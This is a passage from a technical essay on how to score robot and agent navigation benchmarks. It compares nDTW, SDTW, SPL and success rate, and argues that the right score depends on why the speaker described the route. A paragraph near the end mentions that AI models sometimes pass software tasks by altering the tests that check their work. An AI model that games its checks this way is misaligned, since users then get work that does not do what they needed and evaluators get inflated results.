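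The survey also describes the divisor in nDTW as the "length" of the reference trajectory, and *P3Nav* has the same ambiguity. Dividing by metres instead of the number of points would raise the score in the hall, but it can lower the score on other routes. On a continuous route with a point every 0.25 metres, the divisor would be about four times too small. The resulting score would be the correct one raised to the fourth power, so 0.90 would fall to 0.66.

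The wording alone doesn't show that either team made this mistake in its code.

Figures can also change when one paper copies them from another. The comparison tables in these papers disagree about several systems.

| System and measure | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| NaVid, success on RxR-CE | 34.5% in Chen and colleagues | 23.8% in Deng and colleagues |
| NavFoM, navigation error on R2R-CE | 3.78 m in Chen and colleagues | 4.61 m in *ABot-N0* |
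| NaVid, success on R2R-CE | 41.9% in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* | 37.4% in Deng and colleagues |
| HarnessVLN, success on R2R-CE | 60.8% in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* | 59.6% in Chen and colleagues |

The first two look like copying errors. Deng and colleagues list 34.5% as NaVid's oracle success and 23.8% as its success rate, while Chen and colleagues list the same numbers as success rate and SPL, one column over. Chen and colleagues also give NavFoM a navigation error of 3.78 metres, which is the figure for ABot-N0 in the next row of their table. The other two differences may come from different versions of a system or paper. Readers who want to rely on a particular figure should look it up in the paper that first reported it.

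### Robot trials without a route score

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including laboratories, cafés, homes and a garden. JanusVLN used a single forward-facing camera and chose small moves directly. CLASH used a panoramic camera to choose waypoints, and planned paths to them with a laser scanner and a map it built as it moved. Each system attempted 100 tasks, once each.

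| Measure | JanusVLN | CLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the robot | 22% | 51% |
| Strict success on the robot | 17% | 37% |
| Oracle success on the robot | 27% | 67% |
| Episodes with a collision | 51% | 7% |

The simulation and robot scores are not directly comparable, because the instructions also changed. On the robot, 70 instructions were step-by-step directions like those in R2R, 20 expressed an intention, such as being tired and wanting to go to the bed, and 10 required going somewhere and coming back. CLASH succeeded on 7 of the intention tasks and none of the return tasks, so it must have succeeded on 44 of the 70 step-by-step ones, or 63%, which is close to its 66% in simulation. The same calculation for JanusVLN gives 15 of 70, or 21%, so harder instructions don't explain its drop. Collisions explain much of it, since any collision ended the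 episode.

Strict success requires the robot to stop within 3 metres of the target and in a place that satisfies the instruction. If the instruction is to stop after leaving a room, a robot that stops just inside the door passes the ordinary test but fails the strict one. Fourteen of CLASH's 51 successes failed the strict test. The strict measure is an improvement, but it still depends only on where the robot stops.

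None of the reported measures depends on the route, which matters most for the return tasks. In one example, the robot has to go towards the refrigerator, turn around and return to the living room. If it starts in the living room, it could meet both success criteria without going near the refrigerator. Wang and colleagues also describe robots that passed through the correct area but kept going until they ran out of steps, and the success rate counts those runs as failures.

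A route score would have needed little extra equipment. The mapping software recorded the robot's positions on at least some walks, and Wang and colleagues used them to draw its path. They could have driven the robot along the intended route once to record a reference path, then calculated nDTW for each attempt. For episodes that ended in a collision, the score would have measured how closely the robot followed the route before the collision.

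### A reporting recipe

Readers can answer both questions about an agent from a short results table if the table separates successes from failures. Suppose the four walks in the example hall were four attempts by one agent.

| Measure | All attempts | Successes (3) | Failures (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | – | – |
| SPL | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| nDTW | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| SDTW | 0.49 | – | – |

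The success rate shows that the system usually arrives. Separating nDTW by success and failure shows that the failed attempt followed the route more closely than the average successful one, which the overall figures don't show. With more episodes, oracle success would also be useful, as would the median nDTW of the successes and the share of them below a stated value, both of which were useful for GPT-6 Astra.

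These numbers are only comparable if the paper also states how the researchers calculated them:

- **The episodes.** Give the number of episodes, buildings and languages, and publish a list of episode identifiers for any subset. Deng and colleagues use 2,433 US English episodes from RxR-CE, while *From Routes to Steps* counts 3,669 validation episodes in new buildings. State what happened to any episodes without a walkable path.
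- **The distances.** Give the success threshold, and say whether distances are along a walkable path or in a straight line.
- **The reference path.** Say whether nDTW compares the agent with the recorded route or with the shortest path to the goal. In the hall, using the shortest path would give the shortcut agent 1.00 and the exact follower 0.14.
- **The points.** Give the spacing of points on both paths, and confirm that the nDTW divisor counts reference points. Include the score of the reference walk when submitted as an agent path.
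- **The kinds of route.** Report direct and indirect routes separately.
- **The runs.** Say how many times the agent attempted each task, and give the spread over runs. Keep the number of tasks separate from the number of attempts.
- **The individual results.** Publish each episode's agent path and scores. Other researchers can then correct a formula, compare two systems on the episodes where both succeeded, or look up a walk like episode 42 to see why its score was low.

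## Deciding when the route should count and when only the destination

In episode 42, GPT-6 Astra turned back to follow its directions and finished with an nDTW of 27.5%. Whether it navigated well depends on why someone would give those directions. None of the measures reflects that purpose, so even with a complete results table, readers have to decide for themselves.

### The case for scoring the route

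Jain and colleagues defend route scoring partly on safety grounds, since a robot that leaves the described route may end up somewhere dangerous. Ilharco and colleagues add that endpoint-based measures can hide such departures in tasks where the exact sequence is crucial.

Suppose a rescue team has checked the floor of one corridor in a damaged building and tells a robot to carry supplies down it. Another corridor is shorter, but its floor is weak in a way the robot can't see. A score based on arrival gives full marks to a robot that takes the shorter corridor and happens to get across.

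To get from examples like this to a measure such as nDTW, a defender of route scoring needs three claims:

- A person who describes a route wants the robot to take it.
- The reference path is the route that the words describe.
- The further the agent's path lies from the reference path, the worse the agent has obeyed.

All three have to hold before a low nDTW shows disobedience.

### Whether the speaker wants the route

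For R2R, only the destination should count. Anderson and colleagues told the more than 400 people who wrote the instructions that nobody had to follow the marked path exactly, so an agent that takes another corridor to the right room has done all that the writers intended.

RxR asked for directions that would also keep a follower on the path, so leaving the path matters more there. But a program chose each route and the guides were paid to describe it, so they had no reason of their own to prefer one corridor to another. Neither dataset includes a speaker who chose a route for a reason, such as avoiding a wet floor, so an evaluator can't look up a route's purpose.

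The human scores don't settle the matter either, because a high success rate shows that the instructions lead people to the right place, but not that people take the recorded path there. People followed 1,390 of the R2R test instructions with a success rate of 86.4%, and they earned a bonus for stopping within 3 metres of the goal. They walked 11.90 metres on average, about a fifth more than the average shortest path in the test set. In its check with a second annotator, the RxR team also ignored the path taken.

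A defender can reply that a robot seldom knows the speaker's reason and should be cautious. Ignoring the described route could do real harm if somebody cares about it, while following it wastes only a little time if nobody does. At the speeds used earlier for the example hall, the exact follower takes 90 seconds, 57 seconds longer than the shortcut agent. If walking through the wet patch means ten minutes of cleaning up, following the route is better on average whenever the chance that the speaker had such a reason is above 57/600, or 9.5%.

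That is a good argument about how a robot should treat a stranger's directions, but it assumes that wrongly following them does less harm than wrongly ignoring them. This may be false if the robot is carrying urgently needed medicine. The argument is weaker when applied to scoring because an evaluator, unlike the robot, can often find out what the speaker wanted or write the test so that the reason for the directions is known.

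### How people ranked paths

Ilharco and colleagues tested their measures against human preferences. They generated random maps of 225 points on a rough 15-by-15 grid and linked nearby points. To make a path, they picked a random point, repeatedly picked another two or three links away from the last, and joined the chosen points by the shortest connections. Each questionnaire showed one reference path in blue and five alternatives in orange. Raters had to imagine that they had told a robot to take the blue path, then rank the alternatives by answering "which of these orange paths would I prefer it to take?"

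Nine raters ranked the paths in 505 sets of five. Ilharco and colleagues used 265 sets to compare nDTW with measures that don't require success, and 240 to compare SDTW with measures that require it. For each set, they checked which of the two measures being compared correlated better with the human ranking, and they discarded ties.

| Comparison | Sets where the DTW measure agreed better | Sets where the other measure agreed better |
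|---|---|---|
| nDTW against CLS | 162 | 46 |
| nDTW against path length | 242 | 17 |
| nDTW against navigation error | 254 | 9 |
| nDTW against the path's closest distance to the goal | 255 | 9 |
| nDTW against average deviation | 254 | 12 |
| nDTW against maximum deviation | 253 | 12 |
| SDTW against SED | 213 | 26 |
| SDTW against SPL | 219 | 17 |
| SDTW against success rate | 219 | 16 |
| SDTW against oracle success rate | 220 | 14 |

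The counts for average deviation add up to 266, one more than the number of sets, so one of them is probably a misprint.

Many of these wins were easy. Success is a yes-or-no score, so at least four of the ten possible pairs among five paths must tie. Even if success is a sensible measure, it cannot reproduce a full ranking. SDTW also gives every failed path 0, but it can rank the successful ones. SPL can too, but it rewards directness, and the blue paths in this study wander.

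CLS is the strongest alternative to nDTW because it also compares whole paths and gives credit for near misses. nDTW agreed better with the raters in 61% of the 265 sets, CLS did in 17%, and the two tied in 22%. nDTW's lead is clear, but it may be larger than it would be in a building. The random paths can double back or cross themselves, so the order of the points probably matters more than it does on a walk from a bedroom to a kitchen. The test also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, and nine people are a small sample of the public.

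The more basic limit is that the raters saw only coloured lines, with no instruction, no rooms and no reason for the walk. The question was also worded as if the speaker wanted the blue path. The study is therefore good evidence that nDTW ranks paths roughly as people do when they want a particular route, but not of how often people who describe a route want it followed.

A better test of that would give the raters an instruction and a reason for it. One group could rank the four walks in the hall for a visitor who needs to sit down, and another for a speaker who knows about the wet floor. If the two groups disagreed, as seems likely, no measure that uses only the paths could match both.

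### Whether the words describe one path

*GROKE* (Shami, Dey and colleagues, 2026), a system for judging the quality of navigation instructions, treats the meaning of an instruction as the set of all paths that satisfy it, including the reference path. "Turn right and walk to the bench" fits both a straight line across the hall and a gentle curve, and in a building with two parallel corridors it might fit a path along either one.

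R2R instructions can describe a path loosely. For example, three workers described the same path from a pool into a house. One sends the robot to some wine bottles with grapes beside them, and another to a spot with two entryways. The third ends with "stop on the circle on the ground", which is probably a marker in the workers' display. A follower could reasonably stop in three slightly different places, but the dataset stores one path for all three instructions.

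Anderson and colleagues noticed that instruction writers occasionally confused left and right, and they point out that a follower can recover if the instruction mentions enough visible landmarks. An agent that notices the mistake and turns the other way disobeys the literal instruction, but its nDTW goes up because the reference path is the one the writer was looking at. In this case, scoring path fidelity rewards the agent for working out what the writer meant.

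Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) concede in *EmbodiedWorld-200K* that nDTW penalizes valid alternative routes to the same destination. Their dataset contains over 200,000 clips from 3D video games, each with an instruction and the recorded movements. Some instructions, such as "Head to the line of trees", deliberately give no directions, so the recorded path is just the one a player happened to take. The harm is limited because the team cut each clip to have one main direction of travel, which leaves little room for a very different route.

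Feng and colleagues deal with the problem by reporting the distance between the two endpoints alongside nDTW. They keep nDTW because an agent that reaches the right place by an erratic detour would get a perfect score on the endpoint alone. Reporting both is sensible, but the two scores still can't distinguish the erratic agent from one that took another good route, because both finish in the right place with a low nDTW. Telling them apart would require comparing their routes with the instructions or listing more acceptable paths.

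A single reference path is easy to collect, but when instructions are vague, scoring against it favors agents trained on similar routes. If agents resolved the vagueness at random, it would hurt them all equally and their ranking would not change. But a model that has imitated thousands of recorded routes has also learned patterns in the dataset, such as a preference for one kind of doorway. Where the instructions allow two routes, it will choose the recorded one more often than an agent that follows instructions equally well but was trained differently. Jain and colleagues require that only an exact match score perfectly, which builds this advantage into the measure.

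Shami and colleagues reject scores that compare an instruction word by word with a reference instruction, because these scores assume one correct way to describe a route. They cite a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues to support the view that such scores often fail to measure whether an instruction works. But one of their own measures, SDTW, makes a similar assumption, that there is one correct way to walk the route.

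### Whether distance measures disobedience

nDTW can score an agent that breaks an explicit rule above one that obeys it. Suppose a corridor has seven reference points, and the speaker has told the agent not to enter a room beside it. One agent visits six of the points exactly but stands 2 metres inside the room instead of at the other point. Its DTW is 2 metres, so its nDTW is exp(−2/21), or 0.91. Another agent starts at the first point and then walks half a metre to one side of the remaining six, never leaving the corridor. Its DTW is 3 metres, so its nDTW is 0.87.

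Lowering the threshold t from 3 metres to 0.5 reduces the scores to 0.56 and 0.42 but doesn't correct their order, because both paths have the same divisor and only their totals differ. Maximum deviation ranks the two agents correctly, at 2 metres and 0.5 metres. However, it would treat 2 metres into an empty alcove the same as 2 metres into the forbidden room, because distance alone doesn't distinguish a permitted space from a forbidden one.

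An agent can also stay fairly close to the reference path without receiving instructions, so a higher nDTW doesn't necessarily mean that it followed instructions better. Feng and colleagues tested NitroGen, a game-playing model that does not take language as input. Its nDTW was 49.0%, compared with 30.9% for Uni-NaVid and 25.9% for StreamVLN, two navigation models that received the instructions. The navigation models moved in the right general direction more often (about 61%, compared with 40% for NitroGen). Part of the nDTW gap may arise because Feng and colleagues converted each of the navigation models' actions into a single game step, regardless of its original size.

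Even a real departure from the path may not be the agent's fault. *GROKE* scores navigation instructions by having a language-model agent try to follow them on a street map and measuring its success and path agreement. Shami and colleagues treat large deviations as a possible sign that the instruction is ambiguous or incomplete, whereas a navigation benchmark would count them against the agent. One could give the instruction to several people to decide between these readings. If most of them leave the reference path at the same junction, the wording is more likely to be the cause.

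In the ranking study, people's preferences followed ordered distance, which is the best defence of that measure. The defence is fair for an open space such as a blank grid, where every metre off the route is about as bad as any other. It doesn't carry over to a building where some departures are harmless and others are what the route was meant to prevent.

### Four errands

The reason for an errand affects which walk should score higher. Two of the errands here take place in a building with corridors around a square courtyard, 6 metres on each side. The reference path runs from (0,0) through (0,6) to the kitchen at (6,6). The other route there, through (6,0), is also 12 metres long.

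A host gives a guest directions to the kitchen by the first route. A robot that follows the other corridor after getting the same directions arrives just as soon, and nobody loses anything. Success and SPL are the sensible metrics for this errand, and the robot gets 1 on both. Its DTW is 12 metres, because the two corner points are far apart however they are paired, and its nDTW is only 0.26.

Suppose someone has locked a door just beyond (0,6). One robot walks to the door, turns back and goes round the other way to the kitchen. Another walks to the door, stops and reports that it cannot continue. The scores below use distances from the original map, in which the door is open, since that is what a recorded dataset would contain.

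| Walk | Success | SPL | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, takes the other corridor | 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Door locked, turns back and goes round | 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Door locked, stops and reports | 0 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

nDTW gives the robot that stopped about twice the score of the robot that found a way round. SDTW reverses this. Someone waiting for a parcel wants the robot to go round. A guard who chose the first corridor because visitors are sleeping along the other one wants it to stop and ask. The evaluator has to choose the correct response before the test, and has to give the robot a way to report a problem, much as VLN-NF lets an agent report that an object is missing. Without that option, stopping at a locked door looks the same as giving up.

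The forbidden room needs different treatment because entering it even once violates the instruction. On the seven-point route, the agent that entered the room and then reached the goal has an SDTW of 0.91. An agent that stayed out but stopped 4 metres short of the goal has an nDTW of 0.83 and an SDTW of 0. If the room holds a sleeping patient or an open lift shaft, the speaker would rank the second agent higher. Changing the weights on average distance and arrival can't reliably produce that ranking, because the room's boundary isn't part of the score.

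In a guided tour, the route is the purpose. Many tours end where they began, so an agent that never moves could count as successful if only the destination is scored. nDTW does much better, but it can give the same score to a tour that covers every exhibit and one that misses an exhibit. Suppose the ten reference points are ten exhibits. A guide that starts at the first and passes a third of a metre from each of the other nine has a DTW of 3 metres. So does a guide that visits nine exactly but skips one that lies 3 metres from the nearest point on its path. Both have an nDTW of 0.90.

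nDTW also leaves out time. A guide that pauses for a minute exactly at an exhibit adds points at zero distance, so its score doesn't change, and neither does the score of a guide that rushes past. A tour needs a record of how long the guide stayed at each stop.

### Other ways to score a route

The simplest fix for cases like the kitchen errand is to store several reference paths and compare the agent's path with the one it matches best. If both corridors are listed, the robot that took the other corridor scores 1.00. But listing every good route is difficult. A route with three places where two ways are equally good has eight acceptable versions, and an agent still loses credit for a good route that nobody listed. References could come from walks by people who followed the same instruction. The R2R team collected such walks for a third of its test set, but they include failures, which someone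 would have to remove first. Extra references can only raise scores, so researchers would also need to rerun the random-walk baselines.

A scorer can instead check the steps. Someone turns the instruction into an ordered list of places, and a program checks the recorded positions against that list. For the hall, the list is the clock, the statue and the bench. Suppose coming within 3 metres counts as reaching a place, and a step counts only once all the earlier ones have been completed.

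| Agent | Steps completed | nDTW |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 0 of 3 | 0.37 |
| Early-stopping agent | 2 of 3 | 0.72 |
| Exact follower | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Recovering agent | 3 of 3 | 0.61 |

A step check gives the recovering agent full marks because it did everything the speaker asked, though late. It also allows any path between landmarks, which suits an instruction that names places but not the route between them. It would also distinguish the two guided tours, scoring one ten exhibits out of ten and the other nine.

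The drawback is that someone has to write the list. A phrase such as "follow the windows" describes a stretch of the route and has no single point to check, so an agent could zigzag across the hall and still complete all three steps. *GROKE* automates part of this work. A language model splits each instruction into small goals, each a move forward or a turn, and the system matches landmarks by name to places on the map. But the agent itself decides when each goal is complete. For scoring, the check should use the agent's position, since an agent that has misread the instruction may well mark a step complete when it isn't.

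Hiding the destination can make arrival more informative. *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu et al., 2026), a simulator built from 3D map data of Hong Kong, includes a task that gives turn-by-turn directions but no coordinates for the endpoint. The right place is hard to find without the directions, so reaching it is fair evidence that the model used them. GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rate on short walks to a visible, named destination, at 81.3%, but reached only 16.0% of the endpoints in the turn-by-turn task, where Kimi-K3 led with 42.0%. Harder routes may explain some of the difference, but an evaluator who ran only the short walks would have picked the wrong model for following directions.

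Some purposes are easiest to state as rules. The constrained task in *UrbanGround* closes certain road segments from the start. Each closure is a line on the map, and an agent that crosses one fails at once, even if it would have reached its destination. The forbidden room needs the same kind of rule, which requires no reference path and lets the agent choose any route that obeys it.

The results show why a combined score is hard to interpret. The 12 models succeeded in 0% to 6.7% of the constrained episodes, but they also reached only 0% to 5.0% of distant destinations when there were no closures. The low constrained scores are therefore not good evidence of widespread disobedience, since most of the models would probably have failed even without crossing any line.

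Ju and colleagues separate the two faults in another task, where a road closes after the agent has set off. A notice announces the closure once, and the map continues to show it. The models complied with the closure in 10.0% to 46.7% of episodes. Claude-Opus-5 complied most often but never reached the destination. Because an agent can comply by standing still, reports need to give compliance and arrival rates side by side, preferably with the share of episodes in which the agent both arrived and complied.

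A map of permitted ground, applied to every task, catches some faults that the instructions don't mention. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find out which bank stood next to a certain pharmacy. It answered correctly, but it walked straight across the road to get close enough to read the sign. Most people would object to that, even though nobody had described a route or mentioned the crossing. A reference path wouldn't have helped much, since many routes to the pharmacy were acceptable. But a rule about permitted ground covers only what its author thought of. In a task with moving pedestrians, the agents spent 90.6% to 98.6% of their movement time on the pedestrian network, the paths that the city's map data marks for walking, yet they collided with someone in 76.3% to 90.0% of episodes.

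Rules can also be too literal. An agent that crosses the very end of a closure line fails as completely as one that walks down the middle of the closed road. That small overlap may matter a great deal if the road is closed because of falling masonry, but it may not matter at all if the closure only protects fresh paint. When a rule's purpose is measurable, the evaluator can score it directly. For example, *UrbanGround* records whether an agent is exposed to rain, so a test of "take the covered way" could count the seconds of exposure and ignore which covered way the agent took.

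Evaluators of software agents also have to decide whether to score only the outcome or also whether the agent reached it in a permitted way. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If a model passes some of the longest tasks only by cheating, for example by altering the test that checks its work, counting those runs as successes rather than failures gives it a longer time horizon. A single time horizon is therefore of little use without the rule for scoring such runs. Cheating is more like crossing the wet floor than taking the other corridor, because a robot that takes the other corridor still reaches the kitchen, whereas a program that cheats on its test may not do what the user needed.

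### Choosing a score

Evaluators should choose the score before the test, based on what would make the person giving the instruction complain. A visitor looking for the kitchen would complain about arriving late, and a nurse would complain about a robot in the patient's room. The table lists a main score for each kind of purpose and a second figure to expose its most likely failure.

| Why the speaker described the route | Main score | Report with it | Example |
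|---|---|---|---|
| To help the agent find the destination | Success rate and SPL | Navigation error | Directions to a kitchen |
| To keep the agent away from something | Share of runs that arrived without breaking the rule | Arrival and rule-breaking separately | A forbidden room, a wet floor |
| To have it visit places on the way | Steps completed in order | Time spent at each stop | A guided tour, an errand with a key |
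| To have it keep to one exact line | nDTW, with both paths sampled alike | Maximum deviation and success rate | A corridor that rescuers have checked |
| To get a delivery through, by any safe way | Success rate, with detours allowed | Time or distance lost | A parcel and a locked door |
| To use the only permitted way | Correct stops and reports when the way is blocked | Success when the way is open | A guard's route and a locked door |
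| Unknown, but the writers aimed only at the goal | Success rate and SPL | nDTW, as a description of the path | R2R |
| Unknown, but the writers tried to keep followers on the path | Success rate and nDTW, side by side | SDTW, and results for indirect routes | RxR |
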